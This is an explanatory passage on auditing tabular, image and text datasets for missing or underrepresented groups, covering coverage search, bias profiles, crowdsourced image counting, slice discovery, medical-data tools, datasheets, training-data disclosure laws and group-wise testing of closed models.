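The cost of filling a gap depends on both the price of a source's records and the share of them that come from the missing group. If one clinic charges $10 a record and 2% of its patients are Native American, each Native American record costs $500 on average. At a clinic that charges $30 a record and has 15% Native American patients, each one costs $200 on average. When these percentages are unknown, *Representation Bias* (Pathak and Tandel, 2025) suggests methods that sample from each source and gradually shift towards the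 best one.

*Chameleon* (2024) uses the same search to decide which groups need synthetic examples. Adding these examples can raise a group's count to any minimum the auditor sets, but they contain only what the generator has learned about the group, so an audit should report real and synthetic examples separately.

### Checking labels and proxies with a Data Bias Profile

Having enough people in every group won't help if their labels are wrong. Ceccon and colleagues propose a Data Bias Profile, three measures that an auditor can compute from the table alone. It compares one advantaged group with one disadvantaged group.

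*Representation difference* is the advantaged group's share of the data minus the disadvantaged group's share. It detects unequal numbers, but like the representation rate, it doesn't show whether the population is equally uneven or whether the data include enough people from the smaller group. A 95-to-5 split has a difference of 0.9 whether the smaller group has 5 people or 5 million.

*Separation difference* is meant to detect label bias. The auditor trains a model that gives each person a score, then asks how often it ranks someone with a positive label above someone with a negative one. Wrong labels in the disadvantaged group should make this harder there. The measure averages two comparisons:

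within groups = (how often the ranking is right inside the advantaged group) − (how often it is right inside the disadvantaged group)

across groups = (how often advantaged positives rank above disadvantaged negatives) − (how often disadvantaged positives rank above advantaged negatives)

If the within-group figures are 0.85 and 0.80 and the cross-group figures are 0.92 and 0.70, the separation difference is (0.05 + 0.22) / 2 = 0.135. A positive value is a reason to inspect the labels, but it doesn't prove they are wrong. Borrowers with thin credit files are harder to rank even if every label is correct. If one group really has more positive cases, a model will tend to give its members higher scores, which raises the cross-group difference. Ceccon and colleagues accept that numbers alone may not be enough to distinguish biased data from real differences between groups.

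The measure can also miss label bias that follows a consistent rule. For example, some health systems used cost as a label for medical need. The within-group comparison would have shown little of this bias, because cost was equally predictable for both races.

The *predictability of the protected attribute* measures proxies with the score described earlier, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. It shows how much information about the group is available, but not whether a model uses that information or whether that use causes harm.

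The researchers tested the profile by adding one kind of bias at a time. Each measure generally rose with the bias it was designed to detect and stayed fairly flat otherwise, though the separation difference barely responded to wrong labels in the criminal records. When they removed nearly all of the disadvantaged group, the separation and predictability measures became erratic because so few of its members remained. The profile is therefore least reliable for the smallest groups.

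Their published figures also show how little a lopsided count can reveal about a model. The table compares two of the measures with the equal opportunity gap of a model trained on the full data:

| Data and attribute | Representation difference | Predictability | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, race | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.05 |
| Skin conditions, skin type | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.09 |
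| German credit, age | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Census income, sex | 0.36 | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| Local crime rates, race | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| Chest X-rays, sex | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Census income, marital status | −0.04 | 0.99 | 0.36 |

The two largest gaps occur in datasets with nearly balanced groups and strong proxies. Strong proxies can also be harmless, since an X-ray reveals a patient's sex almost perfectly and the gap in the X-ray data is close to zero. Seven comparisons are too few for a general rule, and the profile has no thresholds for too much bias. It is most useful for deciding what to look at next. For example, removing the single strongest proxy greatly reduced the differences between groups in the marital status data but did almost nothing in the employment data.

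Auditors who compare labels or model results across many combinations of attributes will also get false alarms. Older Black women might have a low approval rate simply because older people, Black people and women each do, with no additional effect from the combination. Shukla (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, built 150 artificial datasets in which the combinations had no effect of their own. A standard test still flagged an average of 66.1 combinations per dataset. Shukla's alternative predicts each combination's result from its separate attributes and flags only those that differ from the prediction. It flagged 0.09 per dataset, and it found 84% of the real combination effects that Shukla planted, compared with 32% for a corrected version of the standard test. This method helps locate the cause of a disparity, but a group is still disadvantaged when its separate attributes fully explain its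 low approval rate.

### How small is too small?

The coverage search needs a minimum count, and published values vary. Asudeh and colleagues cite a survey textbook that recommends 20 to 50 people per minor subgroup, and suggest about 30. *Chameleon* gives 50 as an example, and Tomar kept only combinations of race and sex with at least 25 records. None of these numbers is derived from the specific task. With 30 people and a true error rate of 10%, the standard error of the measured rate is about 5.5 percentage points, so 30 people are enough to detect that a model fails completely on a group but too few to measure a moderate difference in error rates.

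An auditor can base the minimum group size for test data on the precision needed and set a separate minimum for training data, ideally based on how a model's accuracy changes as the group grows. Repeating the search with several minimums is also useful. In the hospital's table, a minimum of 10 gives six maximal uncovered patterns, 30 gives three and 100 gives twelve. The number doesn't rise steadily with the minimum because a broad uncovered pattern replaces the narrower ones it contains. A drop in the number therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the data has improved.

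A single minimum for every group is also crude, because a group whose members vary a lot needs more examples than a uniform one.

### More combinations than people

Every new field multiplies the number of full combinations. The hospital needs at least 720 people to have 30 in each of its 24 combinations. Adding disability (yes or no) and religion (six values) raises this to 8,640 people across 288 combinations. Matilla and colleagues report that US census data can have up to 5,772,124,799 protected subgroups, many times the country's population.

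Most of these gaps are too narrow to act on. In a sample of 1,000 Airbnb listings with 13 fields and a minimum count of 50, Asudeh and colleagues found several thousand maximal uncovered patterns. Only one involved a single field and fewer than 40 involved two, few enough for a person to review. Stopping at two fields also makes the search much faster. With that limit, DeepDiver took about 10 seconds on a million listings with 35 fields. But it would have missed the hospital's older Black women, so the auditor should add any larger combination that matters for the decision.

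The search needs categories, so age and income must be divided into bands, and a band for everyone over 65 can hide the absence of people over 85. Pathak and Tandel describe an alternative that treats a person as covered if at least K records lie within a distance R. This avoids bands but requires deciding how many years of age count as the same distance as $10,000 of income, and that choice can change who counts as covered.

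### Gaps in the reference and in the columns

Errors in a census carry over into any comparison with it. If the census missed a fifth of the region's Native Americans, their true share would be about 5% instead of 4%, and the hospital should expect 50 in its table, not 40. If the dataset and the reference both miss people without a fixed address, comparing them won't reveal the gap. References also go out of date. Hadfield and Konya use religious data from 2010, and they recommend stating the reference's year next to every score. Comparing references from different sources, such as a census and school enrolment figures, can reveal some of these errors.

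Coverage search needs no reference, but it can only combine the columns it receives. The hospital's table has no field for disability, so none of its 60 patterns describes disabled patients, and the search would not report a gap even if the data included no disabled patients. A category can also hide people whose group isn't listed separately. *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025) scores a dataset by the share of expected groups it contains. The hospital would get a full score for race because all four categories appear, but the score doesn't account for groups left off the list of expected ones.

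The auditor should therefore write down which groups matter before opening the file and mark those without a column as "not measured". Asking a random sample of patients about disability would give a rough count. If 200 patients answer and 10 report a disability that affects the task, the estimated share is 5%, or about 50 of the 1,000 patients, with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. The hospital would still not know which of the other 800 patients have such a disability, so it could check the model's errors only on the 10 people it had found.

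## Auditing images, text and undocumented datasets

An auditor can count patients by group using the columns in a hospital's table, but a folder of photographs usually has no field describing the people in them, and a web crawl contains little besides text and URLs. For these datasets, the auditor has to label the people in at least a sample or look for neglected groups by examining a model's errors.

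### Labelling a sample of pictures

The most direct method is to have people label a random sample, much as the hospital could ask a random sample of patients about disability. Having several people label each picture shows how often they disagree.

These labels record how someone looks to a stranger. They may be enough to check whether a face detector was trained on varied faces, but they are weak evidence of how a person would describe their own ethnicity and no evidence of most disabilities.

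Auditors often classify skin colour with the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six types. Dermatologists designed it to describe how skin reacts to sunlight, and it distinguishes poorly between darker shades. The Monk scale, which the sociologist Ellis Monk developed and Google released in 2022, has ten shades chosen to cover a wider range. On either scale, lighting can change the rating a person receives. People of the same race can also have very different skin tones, so a dataset with a good range of tones doesn't necessarily have a good range of ethnic groups.

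Location is another partial substitute. Some image files contain coordinates, and captions or photographers' profiles may name a place. *Mitigating Source Bias for Fairer Weak Supervision* (2023) notes that object recognition can vary with where a photograph was taken. Mapping the images is therefore useful in itself. Location is weaker evidence about the people pictured, since a tourist's photographs of Kenya may show mostly other tourists.

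### Asking about fifty pictures at once

An auditor can check whether a dataset has at least 50 women without labeling every face. In *Data Coverage for Detecting Representation Bias in Image Datasets*, Mousavi, Shahbazi and Asudeh (2023) show online workers a set of pictures and ask whether it includes any women. If the answer is no, the algorithm rules out the whole set; if it is yes, the algorithm splits the set in half and repeats the question.

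Their small example has 16 pictures and a minimum of three women:

1. The full set includes a woman, so there is at least one.
2. Each half of eight includes a woman, so there are at least two.
3. The first quarter has none, so the second quarter must have one, and nobody needs to ask. The same happens with the third and fourth quarters.
4. The second quarter splits into two pairs, and both include a woman. That makes three, and the search stops after seven questions.

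The researchers tried this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay, using pictures of 215 women and 1,307 men. They started with sets of 50 pictures and took the majority answer of three workers. Confirming that there were at least 50 women took 71 to 75 questions, compared with 284 to 386 when workers saw one picture at a time. Of the 660 individual answers, 1.36% were wrong, and the errors didn't change any result.

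This was an easy test, though. A random set of 50 from that collection would include about seven women, so workers rarely had to spot a lone woman among 49 men. Missing her would matter more, because a wrong "no" removes the whole set.

Showing that a group is too small also takes more questions than showing that it is large enough. The search can stop once it has found 50 women, but if there are only 20, it has to rule out every other picture. For 3,000 faces with 20 women, the method needed 221 questions, still far fewer than one per face. The first 60 each cover a set of 50 faces, which leaves about eight questions for each woman.

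An auditor can check for several rare groups with one question, such as whether a set of images includes anyone who looks Native American, Asian or Middle Eastern. If the three groups together fall below the minimum, each of them does too. Otherwise, the auditor has to check them separately.

A group's low count in a dataset doesn't show how badly a model will do on that group. Mousavi and colleagues trained a model to tell open eyes from closed ones without any pictures of people in glasses. It was right 91.5% of the time overall but 81% of the time for people with glasses, and adding 20 to 100 pictures of people in glasses to each class narrowed the gap. When they trained a model to tell men from women using only white faces, its accuracy on Black faces differed from its overall accuracy by just 1 percentage point.

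### Why a classifier can share the gap

Software that guesses sex from a face is cheaper than paying people, but it can be badly wrong about a scarce group. Mousavi and colleagues ran three classifiers on the 3,000 faces that included 20 women. The counts below follow from their published percentages:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Faces labelled female | Actually women |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFace with the OpenCV face detector | 96.5% | 100 | 8 |
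| DeepFace with the RetinaFace detector | 96.4% | 109 | 11 |
| Another neural network | 97.6% | 88 | 19 |

With a minimum of 50, all three would have told the auditor that the dataset had enough women. The first classifier recognised 40% of the women and mistook about 3% of the men for women:

faces labelled female = 20 × 0.40 + 2,980 × 0.031 ≈ 8 + 92 = 100

The rarer the group, the more the second term dominates. On another collection, with 403 women among 994 people, DeepFace made the opposite mistake. It labelled only about half of the women as female, though nearly everyone it labelled female was a woman. An auditor therefore can't use the error rate from one dataset to correct the count in another.

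A classifier may also have been trained on data with the same gap as the dataset under audit. If its training data included few dark-skinned women, it may mislabel those in the audited dataset, and the auditors will miss them. Retraining it on the audited dataset wouldn't help, because that dataset has too few dark-skinned women as well.

Classifiers are more useful for deciding which pictures people should look at. Mousavi and colleagues took the faces that a classifier had labelled female and asked workers whether a set included anyone who was not a woman. With a precise classifier, this cut the number of questions from 80 to between 14 and 17. On the faces with 20 women, it cut the number from 221 to between 122 and 143. But on a set with 200 women, it raised the number from 51 to between 69 and 97, because workers had to remove so many men the classifier had labelled female.

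### Finding clusters of failures

*Slice discovery* starts from the model's errors, so the auditor doesn't have to think of a group first. It looks for clusters of similar images on which the model does badly. *Domino* (2022) gives the example of a model that detects collapsed lungs. Many patients with a collapsed lung already have a chest drain, so the model may learn to look for the drain. It would then fail on two clusters: healthy lungs with a drain and collapsed lungs without one.

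The usual steps are:

1. Run the model on labelled pictures that it didn't train on.
2. Convert each picture into a list of numbers, so that similar pictures have similar lists.
3. Group the pictures by both similarity and type of error.
4. Describe in words what the pictures in each cluster have in common.
5. Collect new pictures that fit the description and measure the model's accuracy on them.

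Many studies stop at step 4. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, went on to step 5. They showed 15 people 40 clusters and checked the resulting 180 descriptions against new pictures. People who saw clusters from two leading algorithms were more likely to identify a real weakness than people who saw randomly selected errors. But a description that fitted most of a cluster's pictures was no more likely to be correct than one that fitted few, and different people often described the same cluster differently.

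A cluster can mislead because the algorithm selects for errors. Suppose that a test set has 200 pictures of women in headscarves and the model gets 20 of them wrong, the same 10% error rate as for everyone else. If the algorithm groups 18 of those errors with 2 of the pictures the model got right, it produces a cluster of women in headscarves with a 90% error rate. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) therefore recommends using such clusters to generate hypotheses, then testing each hypothesis by gathering every picture that fits the description.

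Some tools use a language model to describe the clusters, which raises the same problem as using classifiers. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) warn that these descriptions can be inaccurate or inherit the language model's biases. Their alternative works on models that first predict named concepts, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then base the diagnosis on them. It finds the concepts that contribute most to wrong diagnoses, clusters the errors by those concepts, and names the ones that define each cluster. It recovered known failures better than earlier methods, but it can name only concepts that someone has chosen, so it can't explain errors by "dark skin" if that concept isn't on the list.

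These tools are hard to compare because the field has no standard test, as *HiBug2* (2025) points out. The tools also can't find a group that is missing from the test images.

### Reading a text collection

An audit of text usually begins with software that labels each document's language. People who know the language then read a random sample, because most of the text labelled as a small language can turn out to be something else. In *Quality at a Glance* (2022), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues did this for 205 single-language collections from five widely used datasets. At least 15 of the collections contained no usable text, so a developer who had only counted the labels would have recorded those languages as present when they were not.

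Dialect classifiers need the same check. Native speakers found no features of African American English in more than half of the documents flagged by the classifier behind most estimates of the dialect on the web. An auditor can correct for such errors by reading a random sample of the flagged documents. If the classifier flags 1,000 documents and readers confirm 30 out of a sample of 100, then an estimated 300 of the flagged documents contain the dialect, with a standard error of about 46.

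The number of documents that the classifier missed is harder to estimate. If one in 1,000 unflagged documents is in the dialect, someone would have to read about 1,000 to find one. Recordings or writing from known speakers of the dialect give a better estimate of how often the classifier misses it, provided the samples resemble web text.

To see who is written about, auditors count identity terms such as "she", "Deaf" or "Muslim". Meta did this for Llama 2, a language model it released in 2023 without its training data. Among documents with pronouns from its list, about 51% contained "he" or a related form, and 28% contained "she" or a related form. The steps are simple:

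- List the terms, including those that members of the group use for themselves.
- Count the documents that contain each term, so that one long page doesn't dominate.
- Read a sample of the matches to remove other meanings, such as "Black Friday".
- Compare the words that appear near each term.

Counting the words that name a group measures how often the group is mentioned, but its members may have written very few of those mentions. A collection could mention deaf people thousands of times, all in medical articles by hearing doctors. Writers also tend to leave out what they think of as the default, so "white" may be rare in text that is mostly about white people.

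Tracing sources helps distinguish these cases. The auditor groups documents by website, ranks the sites by number of words, and finds out who runs the largest ones. The auditor then takes a random sample of the remaining documents, which come from thousands of small sites, too many to look up individually. This can show, for example, that most of the text about a group comes from two charities and an encyclopedia, though it won't identify individual authors.

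### The Johns Hopkins and FDA tool for medical data

In July 2026, researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced G-AUDIT, a tool for finding hidden biases in medical datasets before anyone trains a model. ICT&Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) gives an example of the kind of problem the tool is meant to catch. Two clinics contributed pictures of skin lesions, and one treated many more patients at high risk of cancer. That clinic used a different camera and often included a ruler in the picture, so a model could learn to associate the ruler with cancer.

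The study appeared in *npj Digital Medicine*. In an earlier version, Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, explain that the tool gives two scores to each recorded attribute, such as age or year of collection:

- *Utility* is how much knowing the attribute helps to predict the label.
- *Detectability* is how well a model can work out the attribute from the picture, text or table.

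An attribute with high scores on both is a possible shortcut. An expert then has to decide whether it is a legitimate medical clue. These are the scores for a public collection of 25,331 skin images, with lesions labelled malignant or benign:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
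| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The top three probably reflect which clinic or camera produced the image. The researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions, but a model could still predict the original height and width.

They also tested 5,201 passages from medical records, labelled for whether doctors had used stigmatising language. In two of the three tasks, the clinical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex. But specialty can be a strong proxy for race or sex, since all the obstetrics patients in these records were women and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. The third dataset contained 34,386 intensive care records, labelled by whether the patient died. Many of its most detectable attributes were flags for missing values, such as an unrecorded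 temperature.

To estimate the possible damage, the researchers planted an artificial marker that was as closely related to the label as the real attributes were, then reversed the relationship in the test data. The models' ability to rank positive cases above negative ones fell by about 0.2 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is a worst case, since the pattern is unlikely to reverse completely in a real clinic.

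G-AUDIT is useful for finding shortcuts but poorly suited to finding missing groups. It can only test recorded attributes. The skin analysis excluded images with any missing attribute, and in the intensive care data the researchers merged or dropped categories with fewer than 100 people, including Guatemalan and Honduran patients where necessary. Utility also measures how much an attribute helps across the whole dataset, so a group in 1% of the images can hardly raise the score. Skin colour's score of zero therefore doesn't show that the data includes enough people with dark skin.

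### Documentation as an audit

Much of this detective work would be unnecessary if the people who built a dataset wrote down whom it left out. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, first released in 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with answers to a standard list of more than 50 questions. Several of them ask about missing people:

- Is the dataset a sample of something larger, and if so, is it representative? How did its makers check?
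- Does it identify groups, for example by age or gender, and how large is each?
- Is any information missing from individual records, and why?

Filling in the datasheet can expose a gap, because a curator who has to report the size of each group must either count its members or admit that nobody has.

STANDING Together, an international project on health data, published two sets of recommendations, 29 in total, in December 2024 after consulting more than 350 people in 58 countries. The project asks people who document datasets to report who is in the data, how they recorded and grouped attributes such as ethnicity, and which people may be missing and why. It asks people who use the data to identify groups at risk of worse results in their own setting and check performance for each group, which matters because a curator can't foresee every use.

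There is some evidence that datasheets change what developers notice. In a 2021 study by Karen Boyd, 23 machine-learning engineers thought aloud while working on a deliberately problematic dataset. The 11 who had a datasheet raised ethical issues earlier and more often than the others. The study was small and looked at what people said during one task, so it doesn't show that they would collect better data. Datasheets also help only if someone fills them in, and most dataset pages on Hugging Face contain little information about bias. The STANDING Together recommendations are too recent for much change in hospital data to be visible.

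### What disclosure laws reveal about closed models

The EU's AI Act now requires developers of general-purpose models, including those that keep their training data secret, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. The European Commission's template covers the main public datasets, the kinds of licensed, user and synthetic data, and the largest websites the developer scraped. The list of websites must usually include the top 10% of scraped domains by amount of content, with a lower requirement for small companies.

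California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary has twelve categories, including the sources and types of data, copyrighted and personal material, cleaning and filtering, and the use of synthetic data. None requires a breakdown by race, sex, age or disability.

The first disclosures have been vague. Orr (2026) notes in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that OpenAI's disclosure lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data. These categories are too broad to show whether a model was trained on much Khmer or any writing by Deaf people. Orr partly blames copyright lawsuits, which give companies a reason to say as little as possible. xAI has also challenged the California law, arguing that it forces the company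 to reveal trade secrets. A federal court ruled against xAI in March 2026, and the company is appealing.

Orr argues that a list of a dataset's contents, however detailed, hides the decisions that matter. The order in which a web crawler collects pages, for example, can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites from established institutions. Documentation written afterwards tends to make improvised choices look orderly, which makes it hard to see that anyone could have chosen differently. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (Smith, Deng and colleagues, 2025) recommends that teams record, as they go, why they made each decision and rejected the alternatives.

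The case for summaries is that outsiders need to know what is in a dataset before they can object to it. With a summary, copyright holders and privacy groups can check whether their interests are at stake, and customers can compare products. A list of scraped websites could also show that a model's Swahili training text comes mainly from Bible translations.

The audit of C4 supports both sides. A list of the finished dataset's contents would not have revealed how much African American English the blocklist had removed. To measure that, researchers needed the filter and the original pages, but they didn't need to know why the developers had chosen that filter. Auditors measuring representation gaps would probably learn more from a description of the filtering steps, with samples from before and after each one, than from a statement of reasons. The reasons matter more to someone who wants to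 argue for a different filter.

### Testing a closed model by group

An outsider can still test a closed model on examples from different groups, but can infer little about its training data from the results. If the model makes more errors on Nigerian English than on American English, the developer may have included too little Nigerian English, or plenty with bad labels. A later round of training may also have pushed the model towards American usage. Equal error rates don't prove that both groups were in the data, because what a model learns from one group often carries over to another.

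Another test is to change a single word in the input and compare the model's outputs. SmarterArticles' *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (2026) describes an October 2026 experiment in which teams of language models assessed emergency patients. The researchers made copies of real cases that differed only in the stated race. In 57 of 60 runs, the teams rated the case as more urgent when it described the patient as Black than when it gave no race. The other three showed no difference.

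This is strong evidence that the word affected the decision. It doesn't show which rating was medically right, or whether the effect came from real differences in the training records, from stereotypes in web text, or from later training meant to prevent neglect of Black patients. The test would also miss bias triggered by dialect, surname or address, since those stayed the same.

Auditors can infer something about some models' data from the tokeniser, the component that splits text into pieces. Developers usually build it by repeatedly merging the most frequent pairs of characters or fragments in a large sample of text, so the order of the merges reveals what the sample contained. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu et al., 2024) used this order to estimate that about 39% of the text behind the tokeniser of OpenAI's GPT-4o was not in English. The text used to train the model itself may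 have a different mix, and a language's share doesn't show which of its speakers wrote the text.
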